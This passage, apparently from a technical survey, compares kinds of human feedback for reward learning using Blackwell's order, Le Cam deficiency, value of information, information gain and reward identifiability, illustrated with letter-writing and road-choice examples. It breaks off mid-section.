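The critique is not bounded, since naming one letter rules out the other. A second theorem covers this case because it requires only the lower-ranked kind to be bounded. For t < 1, the critique's divergence is log 2/(1 − t) and the comparison's is at most log 1.25/(1 − t). For t ≥ 1, the critique's is infinite. The critique's divergence is therefore always at least 3.1 times as high, and in very large samples one critique is about as informative as 3.1 comparisons. The ratio is lower in smaller samples, where, for example, ten critiques rank above 24 comparisons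 but not above 25.

Real critics make mistakes, and the theorem can be used to calculate how often they can be wrong before this result fails. Mu and colleagues confirm a conjecture by Azrieli that, for pairs like this one, it is enough to check the divergence at t = 1/2. By this test, critiques from a critic who speaks half the time rank above 80%-accurate comparisons in large samples if the critic is right more than 90% of the time when speaking. If the critic is right at most 80% of the time, the comparison ranks above the critique. Between those values, neither ranks above the other for any number of answers, as long as the number is the same for both.

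Before the samples are large enough for the ranking to hold permanently, it can hold at one size and fail at the next. With the original error-free critic and comparisons that are 90% accurate, critiques rank above the same number of comparisons when there are six or eight of each, but not when there are seven or nine. With ten or more of each, the critiques always rank higher.

The generic condition cannot simply be dropped. Mu and colleagues take a pair that is ranked in large samples and add the same rare answer to both experiments, which is 100 times as likely under one state as under the other. The divergences keep their order, but for every sample size there is some decision for which the lower-divergence experiment is better. These decisions reward acting only when the learner is almost certain, so they depend on the rarest runs of answers. Few practical decisions are like this, but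 Blackwell's order requires the better experiment to be at least as good for every decision.

Reward learning usually involves far more than two candidate reward functions. *Matrix majorization in large samples* (2023) extends the theory to more than two states for experiments with finitely many answers. Haapasalo (2026), in *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments*, extends it to continuous answers, with divergences that compare all the states at once. The conditions are sufficient and almost necessary, but the experiments must be bounded. Feedback that completely rules out a reward function needs separate treatment.

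### What two kinds of feedback have in common

When two kinds of feedback cannot be ranked, it may still be possible to describe the information they share. With two reward functions, there is always a most informative experiment that is a garbling of both. For the comparison and the critique, this experiment gives the right letter with probability 2/3, the wrong letter with probability 1/6, and no letter with probability 1/6. The learner can produce it from the comparison by deleting each answer with probability 1/6, or from the critique by replacing each silence with "A", "B" or nothing, with equal chances.

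The least informative experiment that ranks above both consists of the critique plus, whenever the critic would have been silent, a hunch that is right 60% of the time.

An order is called a lattice if every pair has such a greatest lower bound and least upper bound. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that Blackwell's order is a lattice for two states but not for three or more. With three candidate letters, two kinds of feedback can have several garblings in common, none of which ranks above all the others, so the order does not uniquely define the information that the two kinds share.

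A third candidate also makes rankings harder to check. In another example from Bertschinger and Rauh, the first experiment amounts to a critique that names the wanted letter half the time and is otherwise silent, and the second to a veto that rules out one of the two unwanted letters at random. The critique is at least as good as the veto for every decision between two actions, but not for every decision among three.

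Suppose the learner must discard one of the three letters, gaining 1 if it discards an unwanted letter and losing 5 if it discards the wanted one. With the veto, it always gains 1. With the critique, it gains 1 when the critic speaks, but when the critic is silent its best expected payoff is (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1, so its average payoff is 0. If the learner must instead pick the wanted letter, it has a 67% chance of success with the critique and 50% with the veto.

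### More information in bits, but a worse decision

Ranking feedback by mutual information, the expected number of bits an answer reveals about the reward, gives an order that can change with the prior. Information theorists therefore call one experiment "more capable" than another only if it provides at least as many bits under every prior. An experiment that is at least as informative as another in Blackwell's order is also more capable, but the converse is not always true.

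*Capacity Theorems for Broadcast Channels with Two Channel State Components* (2015) states that an all-or-nothing signal is more capable than a comparison with error rate p exactly when e ≤ H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the error in bits. In the running example, p = 0.2, so the limit is 0.72, and the critic's e is 0.5. The critique therefore provides at least as many bits as the comparison whatever the prior, yet the comparison is better when the learner only has to guess.

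Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, found a case in which removing detail makes feedback more useful. In the tenant example, suppose the user wants a firm letter, a friendly letter or a phone call, and can answer only "write" or "call". In the detailed version, the person answering knows which of the three the user wants. In the coarse version, they forget which letter the user wants, pick one of the two at random, and then answer as they would in the detailed version if the user wanted that letter.

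| What the user wants | Prior probability | Chance of "write", detailed | Chance of "write", coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm letter | 3/8 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Friendly letter | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Phone call | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The detailed answer provides more information than the coarse one, 0.66 bits compared with 0.31. But if the learner can only send the friendly letter or make the call, and gets a reward of 1 for doing what the user wants, its average reward is higher with coarse answers (1/2) than with detailed ones (3/8).

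The detailed answer is much better at identifying users who want the firm letter, but the learner can't earn anything from those users. After a detailed "write", there is only a 25% chance that the user wants the friendly letter, compared with 50% after a coarse "write". This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because a garbling changes an answer after the person has given it. Here, detail is lost before the user answers, which changes how the answer depends on what the user wants.

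The large-sample ranking can also disagree with the ranking by number of bits. Mu and colleagues give an example equivalent to the error-free critic and the 90% comparison. Starting from an even prior, one comparison reduces uncertainty more than one critique does, but critiques rank higher in large samples.

### Measuring how far a ranking fails

Le Cam's deficiency measures how close A can come to simulating B exactly. It is the smallest ε for which some garbling of A has answer probabilities within ε of B's under every reward function. The distance used is total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) surveys work on the deficiency.

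Wang (2026) explains in *Complementary Information Sources* that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, the deficiency equals the most a learner could lose in any decision by having A instead of B. Setting ε to 0 recovers Blackwell's theorem (*On Experiments*, 2025).

From the critique, the learner can simulate a comparison that is 75% accurate, 0.05 short of the real one, and no rule does better. To simulate the critique from the comparison, the learner repeats half the comparison's answers and suppresses the rest. The result is right 40% of the time, wrong 10% and silent 50%, which is 0.10 away from the critique. That loss occurs when a right letter scores 1, a wrong one 0 and sending nothing 0.8, since the critique then gives an average score of 0.9 and the comparison 0.8. Neither kind ranks above the other, but the loss from having the comparison when the critique would be better can be twice as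 large as the loss from the reverse.

To calculate a deficiency from real feedback, researchers need the probability of each answer under each candidate reward function. They could estimate these probabilities by assigning people known goals and asking for both kinds of feedback on the same drafts. They would need many answers, because with 100 comparisons, an observed accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, more than the 0.05 deficiency in the example. A critic who makes no mistakes in 100 remarks could still have an error rate of 3%. An error rate that small can make an exact ranking impossible but changes the deficiency only slightly, so deficiency is the more sensible quantity to estimate.

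### Considering fewer decisions

Lehmann's order still requires an exact ranking, but only for monotone decisions. In these decisions, states and actions are both ordered, and higher actions become more attractive in higher states. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) points out that Lehmann's order ranks more pairs than Blackwell's because it covers fewer decisions.

Suppose the tenant wants a mild, medium or firm letter, and the learner can ask one of two yes/no questions about a draft:

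| Wanted letter | "Yes" to the sharp question | "Yes" to the dull question |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% |
| Firm | 90% | 70% |

The sharp question doesn't rank above the dull one in Blackwell's order, because a garbling of its answers that matches the dull question's 20% and 50% in the first two rows produces 68% in the third instead of 70%.

The sharp question does rank above the dull one in Lehmann's order. Suppose the learner is deciding whether to make a draft firmer. If a firmer draft helps users who want a medium or firm letter, the learner can act on every "yes" to the sharp question, and it will be right more often for all three kinds of user than with the dull question. If a firmer draft helps only users who want a firm letter, the learner can act on five out of six "yes" answers. It then acts 8% of the time for users who want a mild letter, 50% for medium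 and 75% for firm, which is at least as good as the dull question for each kind of user. The dull question is better only for a decision that isn't monotone, such as whether to take an action with a payoff of 3 if the user wants a mild letter, −8 for a medium one and 5 for a firm one.

Lehmann's order cannot rank the original comparison and critique. Because there are only two reward functions, the actions "send B", "send nothing" and "send A" have a natural order, and the two decisions that favored different kinds of feedback are both monotone.

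To use this order on feedback data, researchers would have to place the candidate reward functions on a single scale, such as firmness, but most reward functions differ in several ways at once. For example, a letter can be too mild, too long and missing a date, and no single scale covers all three.

The answers must also satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means a higher answer always shifts the odds towards higher states. Combining datasets can break this condition. In Wang's example, the chance of a high answer across three states is 20%, 50% and 80% for one question, and 10%, 60% and 90% for another. Each question has the property on its own, but the property fails if the learner receives an answer to one of the two, chosen at random, and knows which question it answers. The second question's high answer is 0.5, 1.2 and 1.125 times as likely as the first's in the three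 states. This ratio rises and then falls, so neither high answer can be consistently ranked above the other.

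## The value of feedback for a particular decision

Blackwell's order doesn't rank the comparison against the critique, because each is better for some decision. Given its prior and the decision it faces, a learner can instead assign each kind of feedback a numerical value and rank them by it. But the ranking may change with the prior, the decision or the price of an answer.

### What an answer adds

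The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action after the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best action without it:

VOI = Σ P(a) · max E[u(action, r) | a] − max E[u(action, r)]

The sum is over the possible answers a, and both maxima are over actions. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, use this definition for recommender systems, where the action is the item to recommend and the payoff is its value to the user. The net value is this value minus the cost of the answer, in the same units.

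Suppose the learner must send one of the two letters and scores 1 for the right one. If both letters are equally likely to be right, its expected score without feedback is 0.50. The 80%-accurate comparison raises this to 0.80, a gain of 0.30, and the critique raises it to 0.75, a gain of 0.25.

Now suppose the learner is already 90% sure that the user wants letter A. A comparison that favours B lowers this belief to 69%, so A is still the better guess. Neither answer changes what the learner sends, so the comparison adds nothing. The critic names B 5% of the time, and the learner then correctly switches, so the critique adds 0.05.

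More generally, if the learner's belief in A is p, and p is at least 50%, the critique adds (1 − p)/2. The comparison adds 0.8 − p if p is below 80%, and nothing otherwise. The two are equally useful when p is 60%.

### Why free feedback cannot hurt on average

None of these values is negative, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for every decision and every prior. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(x, a) be the part of action x's expected payoff that comes from cases where the answer is a:

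f(x, a) = Σ P(r) · P(a | r) · u(x, r), summed over reward functions r

A learner that waits for the answer can choose a different action x for each answer a, so it earns the sum over a of max_x f(x, a). A learner that acts without the answer must choose one x for all answers, so it earns the maximum over x of the sum over a of f(x, a). The first learner never does worse, because it could also choose the same x every time. The two earn the same amount only when a single action is best after every answer, as with the comparison at 90:10.

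Good's theorem also follows from the easy half of Blackwell's theorem, because having no feedback is equivalent to an experiment with only one possible answer, and such an experiment is a garbling of every other experiment.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if the one based on less is also correct. Torsell traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

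The theorem is about averages, so a particular answer can still do harm. When the learner's belief in A is 70%, there is a 14% chance that a mistaken comparison makes it abandon the right letter, and a 24% chance that a correct one makes it switch from the wrong letter to the right one. The difference, 0.10, is the value the comparison adds. The averages also use the learner's own probabilities, so feedback can hurt on average if the learner is wrong about how people answer.

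### Information gain

Expected information gain, the average fall in uncertainty about the reward, doesn't depend on the decision. In bits, it is

I = H(answer) − H(answer | reward)

Here H(answer) is the entropy of the answer as the learner predicts it, and H(answer | reward) is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing feedback by this measure and note that costs are easy to include. A common way is to choose the kind of feedback with the highest ratio of I to cost.

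The rankings by added accuracy and by bits differ in the running example:

| Belief in A beforehand | Comparison adds | Comparison, bits | Critique adds | Critique, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

At 90:10 the comparison still provides 0.10 bits, although the learner would send the same letter without it. Information gain includes any change in the learner's belief, but that change adds to the payoff only if it leads the learner to act differently.

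The second term of the formula matters because an unpredictable answer may not be informative. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould et al., 2025) describes an earlier method that requests demonstrations from wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict. The paper's grid of squares includes a "jail" that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert picks at random and the learner can never predict the choice. Both terms of the formula are equally large in the jail, so the information gain is zero, but the earlier method can keep requesting demonstrations from there forever.

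Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2012), in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, tested a similar rule on film ratings. Their system could ask a user to rate one more film before recommending another. Choosing the film to be rated by value of information improved the recommendations significantly more than choosing at random, especially when the system had few of the user's ratings. Choosing the film with the highest entropy in other people's ratings did about as well as choosing at random. That entropy measures disagreement among other people, which is cruder than information gain about this user, so the test doesn't show that information gain would have done as poorly.

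Information gain remains popular partly because it is often easier to compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists it among the common scores for choosing which comparisons to collect for language models.

### Adding a price

To compare the value of feedback with its price, the learner needs to know how much a right decision is worth. Suppose the right letter is worth $100 more to the tenant than the wrong one. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a comparison costs $1.30. A critique takes three times as long and costs $3.90.

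If the learner can buy only one answer, the comparison has the higher net value when the learner's belief in A is at most 65%, and the critique has the higher net value between 65% and 92%. Above 92%, neither is worth its price. If the right letter is worth only $20, the critique is never the better purchase. The comparison is then worth its price up to a belief of about 73%, and above that the learner should send A without buying an answer.

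Choosing feedback by information gain per dollar gives a different result. The critique provides 1.8 times as many bits as the comparison at even odds and 2.2 times as many at 90:10, but it costs three times as much. This rule therefore selects the comparison in both cases, even though a single comparison cannot change the decision at 90:10.

Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, applies this rule to a choice between comparisons and "indifference adjustments", in which people say how much one attribute would have to change to make two options equally good. The rule selects the adjustment when it provides more bits per unit of time and effort than the comparison. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort, so an adjustment would need to provide only about 15% more bits. Burnat uses the fall in entropy as a proxy for a better decision,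 but this proxy fails for the comparison at 90:10.

People may also decline to answer in the requested form. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) therefore accounts for the probability of getting an answer in each format, as well as the format's cost and information gain.

All these calculations need a prior. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead proposes choosing the feedback that would reduce the learner's error most in the worst case. For a single answer in the running example, this criterion would be too strict to help, because the critic may say nothing and the comparison may be wrong.

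### Answers that are useful only together

Calculations of the value of a single answer are greedy, meaning that they cover only the next answer. Greedy choice can go wrong when answers are complements, that is, when two together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. Boutilier and colleagues warn that a greedy learner cannot find a pair of questions whose answers would change its recommendation only in combination.

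When the learner starts with 90:10 odds that the user wants A, comparisons are complements. One comparison adds nothing, but two that both favour B lower the belief in A to 36%, and the learner switches to B. It switches correctly in 6.4% of all cases and wrongly in 3.6%, so two comparisons add 0.028.

A learner that plans ahead can also save money by stopping early. Suppose it asks for up to three comparisons, stops as soon as one favours A, and sends B only if all three favour B. This plan uses 1.36 comparisons on average, which cost $1.77, and adds 0.044, worth $4.40, so its net value is $2.63. The net value is $1.10 for one critique and $2.20 for asking for critiques until the critic speaks. The greedy calculation of value therefore leads to the wrong kind of feedback here, while the rule based on bits per dollar happens to lead to the right one.

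Information gain avoids this problem because it has diminishing returns when answers are independent given the reward. An earlier answer makes the next one easier to predict on average, which lowers H(answer) but leaves H(answer | reward) unchanged. At 90:10, the first comparison provides 0.10 bits but adds no value, while the second provides 0.09 bits and adds 0.028 in value. A learner that maximises bits doesn't stall at the first comparison, but it has no reason to stop later either, because every further comparison provides some information. Vendrov and colleagues suggest using the value of information to decide when to stop asking.

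The full solution is to plan the whole sequence of questions and answers as one decision problem. Boutilier and colleagues leave this to future work because of the computation it requires, and Vendrov and colleagues also use the greedy rule.

### When a little information is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem. It applies to finitely many states and answers, and a parameter θ sets the amount of information, with θ = 0 giving none. The theorem requires that the answer probabilities change smoothly as θ rises from zero and that, while θ is small, the best action stays close to what the decision maker would do without information.

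Suppose the tenant is equally likely to want a fully friendly letter, at 0 on a scale of firmness, or a fully firm one, at 1. The learner can send any letter on the scale, and loses the square of its distance from the right one. If comparisons are accurate with probability 0.5 + θ, the learner sends the letter at 0.5 + θ or 0.5 − θ, depending on the answer, and the comparison reduces the expected loss by θ². The reduction is 0.01 for a comparison that is 60% accurate and 0.09 for one that is 80% accurate. Tripling the accuracy above chance therefore makes the comparison nine times as valuable, even though every answer changes the letter.

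Chade and Schlee explain two ways the result can fail, and both occur in the two-letter example. One is a tie between actions. At even odds, the learner has no reason to prefer either letter, so even a 51%-accurate comparison adds 0.01. At 90:10 odds, there is no tie, and a comparison adds nothing until it is more than 90% accurate.

The result can also fail when answers are rare but conclusive. A critic who speaks only 1% of the time but is always right adds only 0.001 at 90:10, but this value rises in proportion to how often the critic speaks. Occasional conclusive answers can therefore be more useful than frequent weak hints to a learner who already has a strong opinion.

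The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, uses a measure such as the expected fall in entropy and lets the decision maker choose the best experiment of a given size. The first unit of information then always has positive value, and later units are never more valuable than earlier ones. If the decision maker instead gets the least useful experiment of that size, the first unit is almost always worthless. At 90:10, the 80% comparison and an error-free critic who speaks 22% of the time both provide 0.10 bits, but the comparison adds no value, while the critic adds 0.022.

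### Questions aimed at the decision

Vendrov and colleagues note that often only a small part of the available information is relevant to the decision. They search for the comparison with the highest value of information. This is hard with a large catalogue, because a million items form about 500 billion pairs.

A result by Viappiani and Boutilier makes the search easier. The learner starts with any two items, works out what it would recommend after each possible answer, and asks the user to compare those two recommendations instead. For example, if it planned to ask about a furious letter and a grovelling one, but would send a fairly firm letter after one answer and a fairly warm letter after the other, it should ask about the fairly firm and fairly warm letters. If users always pick the option they like better, this change never lowers the value of the question, because users choose the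 better recommendation themselves instead of leaving the learner to infer it. With noisy answers, the value can fall, but only by a limited amount.

The same approach works for questions with more than two options. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), building the set by adding the best option at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible set's expected utility, if answers are noise-free. This guarantee covers only the options within one question, so choosing questions greedily is still a problem.

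For machines that act over many steps, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) defines the value of a comparison as the expected change in the value of the machine's current situation. Other methods keep information gain but change what the information is about:

- Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, learn the reward only until the remaining candidates are equivalent for some purpose, such as ranking behaviours in the same order.
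- *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds two policies (rules for choosing actions) that might both be optimal and whose difference in reward is most uncertain. It then asks the question that provides the most information about that difference.
- Bajgar and colleagues consider each situation and each alternative action, and classify the current policy's choice as correct, approximately correct or incorrect by comparison. They request the demonstration that provides the most information about these classifications.

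These methods avoid collecting details that don't affect the choice of action. Once a robot knows that the left path is better than the right one, it doesn't need to know by how much. But information about the best action isn't the same as value. In the two-letter example, knowing the reward is the same as knowing the best letter, so the comparison at 90:10 provides 0.10 bits about the best letter but adds no value.

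### Learning while acting

In the examples so far, the learner collects feedback before it acts. In online RLHF, the system's behaviour determines which results people compare, so it has to balance doing well now against learning what will help it later. Information-directed sampling does this by adding an information term to the expected reward.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, apply the method to comparisons. In each round, the system produces one trajectory with a fixed baseline policy and another with a policy π of its choice, and a person picks the better one according to the Bradley–Terry model. The system chooses π to maximise

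E[V(π)] + (λ/2) · I(χ; data from π)

V(π) is the policy's total reward, and χ is what the system is trying to learn, usually a simplified description of the environment and its rewards. The number λ sets how much reward the system will give up for information.

Regret is the reward lost by not using the best policy from the start. For T rounds of H steps each, with T sufficiently large, Qi and colleagues prove that the expected total regret is at most

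α √(T · H · log K) + Tε + T₀

This bound comes from dividing the possible environments into K groups. Within each group, the value of a policy that is optimal for one environment differs by at most ε between environments. α measures the spread of possible rewards and is at most H + 1, and T₀ is a constant that doesn't grow with T. With ε = 1/T, the average regret per round falls roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

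The proof uses Thompson sampling, in which the system draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it. Information-directed sampling maximises the objective above, so it scores at least as well on that objective as Thompson sampling. For Thompson sampling, the square of a round's expected regret, divided by the information gained in that round, eventually stays below a limit G = α²H. All the rounds together can provide at most log K of information about the group, so the total regret is at most about √(G · T · log K).

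This bound doesn't help choose between kinds of feedback. Qi and colleagues assume that the system's beliefs eventually converge on the true environment, and point out that the bound doesn't depend on the formula linking rewards to choices. A careful judge and a nearly random one therefore give the same leading term. Any difference between them can appear only in T₀ or in how large T must be.

The information term covers the trajectories and the rewards that the system never observes, as well as the person's answer. Qi and colleagues offer a faster version, Approximate-IDS, which leaves the answer out of this term and uses it only to update the system's beliefs. Its bonus for information therefore affects which behaviour the system tries, but not which kind of question it asks.

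## What unlimited feedback of each kind can reveal

Some uncertainty about a reward function can remain no matter how much feedback the learner collects. For example, a driver who always takes the short road never shows how much worse a traffic jam is than a slow trip, even over a million trips. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited feedback of one kind determines the reward function, and ambiguity is the uncertainty that remains.

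*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out the ambiguity of several common kinds of feedback. In its setting, an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions, and the next state may depend partly on chance. A step from state s to state s′ by action a has a reward R(s, a, s′). The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps from the start multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

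### Grouping the reward functions

Skalse and colleagues treat each kind of feedback as a rule that turns a reward function into a complete set of data. For perfect comparisons, the data are a ranking of all trajectories. For noisy comparisons, the data are the probability of each answer for every pair of trajectories, which the learner could measure by asking each question repeatedly. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and no amount of that feedback can tell them apart.

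Feedback A is no more ambiguous than feedback B if any two reward functions with the same A data also have the same B data. A is strictly less ambiguous if there are also two reward functions with the same B data but different A data.

This is Blackwell's order for noiseless experiments. Each reward function leads to exactly one set of data, so every probability in the experiment's table is 0 or 1. If A's groups are at least as fine as B's, the learner can look up the B data that go with its A data, which is a garbling. If B separates two reward functions that A doesn't, they give the same A data but different B data, so no processing of the A data can reproduce the B data. Groupings always form a lattice, so the information that two kinds of feedback share has a unique definition here. Bertschinger and Rauh showed that Blackwell's order on noisy experiments isn't a lattice.

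The order ignores how quickly the learner approaches the limit. In the two-letter example, 80%-accurate comparisons, 90%-accurate comparisons, and critiques from a critic who is silent half the time all tie, because unlimited feedback of any of these kinds reveals which letter the user wants.

The same method shows whether the remaining ambiguity matters. A learner that only needs an optimal policy does not need to distinguish between two reward functions that have the same optimal policies. Feedback is sufficient for a purpose if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the learner must tell apart for that purpose.

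### Changes that the feedback does not show

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes to the reward function that leave the data the same. The best known is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In effect, the agent gains Φ(s) when it enters a state s and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The returns of all trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, so the best choice stays the best. If Φ has the same value at every starting state, comparisons between trajectories with different starts don't change either.

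Another change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. In the earlier example, the short road leads to a quick arrival (reward 3) 90% of the time and to a jam (reward −3) otherwise, so its average reward is 2.4. If the rewards were 2 for a quick arrival and 6 for a jam, the average would still be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. A driver with these rewards would choose between the roads in the same way, but would prefer a jam to a quick arrival.

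The main results, for a known environment and a known β, are:

| Unlimited feedback | Changes to the reward that it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state |
| Policy of a noisy (Boltzmann) demonstrator | Potential shaping; redistribution |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
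| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of trajectories | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of any fragments | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, much more |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every start; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; rewards of unreachable steps |

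Optimal demonstrations are more ambiguous than almost every other kind of feedback. A reward function R′ fits them if some function Ψ satisfies

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under the true reward. Ψ(s) is then the best expected return from s under R′. In the road example, a perfect driver who always takes the short road shows only that its average reward is higher than the long road's.

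This result assumes the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Otherwise the learner can't infer that an unused action is worse, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. The learner must also see the expert's choice in every state. If it sees only the trajectories of an optimal expert, it learns very little about states the expert never visits.

Noisy demonstrations reveal more because they show how strongly the driver prefers one action to another. If β = 1 and the driver takes the short road 92% of the time, the difference in average reward between the two roads equals the log-odds of that choice, ln(0.92/0.08), or about 2.4. But the learner still can't tell how much quick arrivals and jams each contribute to the average.

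An exact return is an ideal rating, free of the problems with human grades. Compared with exact returns of whole trajectories, noisy comparisons lose only a constant, because adding 5 to every return changes no comparison. Comparisons between fragments recover even the constant, because one of the fragments can be empty and have a return of zero. If a person prefers a single step to nothing with probability P, the step's reward is

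R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · ln[P/(1 − P)]

In theory, noisy comparisons of fragments reveal as much as exact ratings of them, but it is hard to imagine asking someone whether they prefer one robot footstep to none.

The table implies that noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave the same ambiguity if chance plays no role and there is only one starting state. This matches the earlier finding that an unlimited supply of either can simulate the other. When chance affects the outcome, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity, because they can show whether the driver prefers a quick arrival to a jam.

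### Why mistakes carry information

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose three letters have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A perfect judge always prefers the letter with the higher reward, and would give the same answers if the rewards were 0, 2 and 3. A Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 would prefer the best letter to the middle one 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. With enough repetitions, the learner can use these frequencies to tell the two cases apart, so it gets cardinal information from ordinal answers.

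This is consistent with the rule that a garbling never adds information, because the judge's error rate depends on the gap in reward, and the noise in a garbling can't.

The result therefore depends on the exact noise model, as Skalse and colleagues emphasise. If the judge made mistakes 10% of the time on every pair, however large the gap, the learner could infer the order but not the size of the gap.

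A more realistic problem is that some differences are harder to notice than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward gap multiplied by an attention level that can vary between pairs, plus a default tendency towards one option. If the default tendency is zero but attention can take any value for each pair, the choice frequencies fit every reward function that ranks the options correctly. If the default tendency can also vary freely, they fit any reward function.

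Ignoring differences in attention can even make a learner rank options in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because they attend most to the difference between B and C. The majority prefers the better option in every pair. If the three pairs appear equally often in the data and C's reward is set to 0, a Bradley–Terry fit gives B about 1.11 and A about 0.98, so it ranks B first.

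The data in this example do conflict with the Bradley–Terry model. Under the model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to those of A over C, but here they add up to 2.4 (0.4 + 2.0), while the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4. Xing found inconsistencies of this type, too large for sampling noise to explain, in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers.

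Measuring error rates directly also requires repeated answers about the same pair. According to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), real preference datasets typically have only one answer per pair. A learner can pool answers across similar pairs, but it must then assume which pairs are similar.

### When knowing the order is not enough

In a fixed environment, most of the feedback that Skalse and colleagues study is enough to find an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are the exception. In the road example, noiseless comparisons of finished trips reveal that the driver prefers a quick arrival to the long road, and the long road to a jam. Rewards of 3, 0 and −3 fit this order, but so do 3, 0 and −30. The short road's average reward is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 in the first case and 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 = −0.3 in the second. The driver should therefore take the short road in the first case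 and the long road in the second, but no number of these comparisons can show which case is true.

How much the order reveals depends on the environment. If each trajectory covered ten trips, the driver could compare nine quick arrivals and one jam with ten trips on the long road. Ignoring discounting, the ten trips by the short road would have a total reward of 24 if the reward for a jam is −3, and a total of −3 if it is −30, so the driver's answer would show which road to take. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments the order of fragments determines the reward up to a positive multiple. In others, it determines only the order of the single-step rewards and which are zero. They don't have an exact result for noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories.

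Preferences between lotteries solve the problem without relying on mistakes. The learner can offer the driver a choice between the long road and a gamble, and vary the gamble's chance of a quick arrival until the driver doesn't mind which one they get. That happens at a 50% chance if a jam has a reward of −3, and at 91% if it has a reward of −30. The answers reveal the relative sizes of the rewards, but the driver has to judge probabilities well.

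### Combining two kinds of feedback

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two kinds of feedback are incomparable, meaning neither is at least as fine as the other, having both leaves strictly less ambiguity than having either alone. Adding a second kind can't increase the ambiguity, because any change to the reward that is undetectable with both kinds is also undetectable with either one alone. The ambiguity strictly decreases because each kind reveals some change that the other doesn't.

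The driver's choices of road, for example, show that the short road has an average reward of 2.4, but they can't rule out a driver who likes jams. Perfect comparisons of finished trips show that the driver dislikes jams, but not by how much. Together, the two kinds of feedback rule out rewards of 2 for a quick arrival and 6 for a jam. They still leave many possibilities, such as 4 and −12, since 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 12 is also 2.4.

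The theorem guarantees some reduction in ambiguity, but the reduction may be small and may not change any decision. In experiments by Baur and colleagues, learning from several feedback types together outperformed learning from one type, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment. Skalse and colleagues are less hopeful about the theoretical gain within a single environment, because most kinds of feedback have similar ambiguities there, so they suggest collecting feedback in several environments.

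### When the environment changes

A learner often has to use a reward function in a different environment from the one where it learned it, such as when a robot trained in simulation starts work in a real building. Ambiguity in the reward function that was harmless in the first environment can then lead to bad decisions.

Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam on the short road from 10% to 50%. The long road still has a reward of 0.

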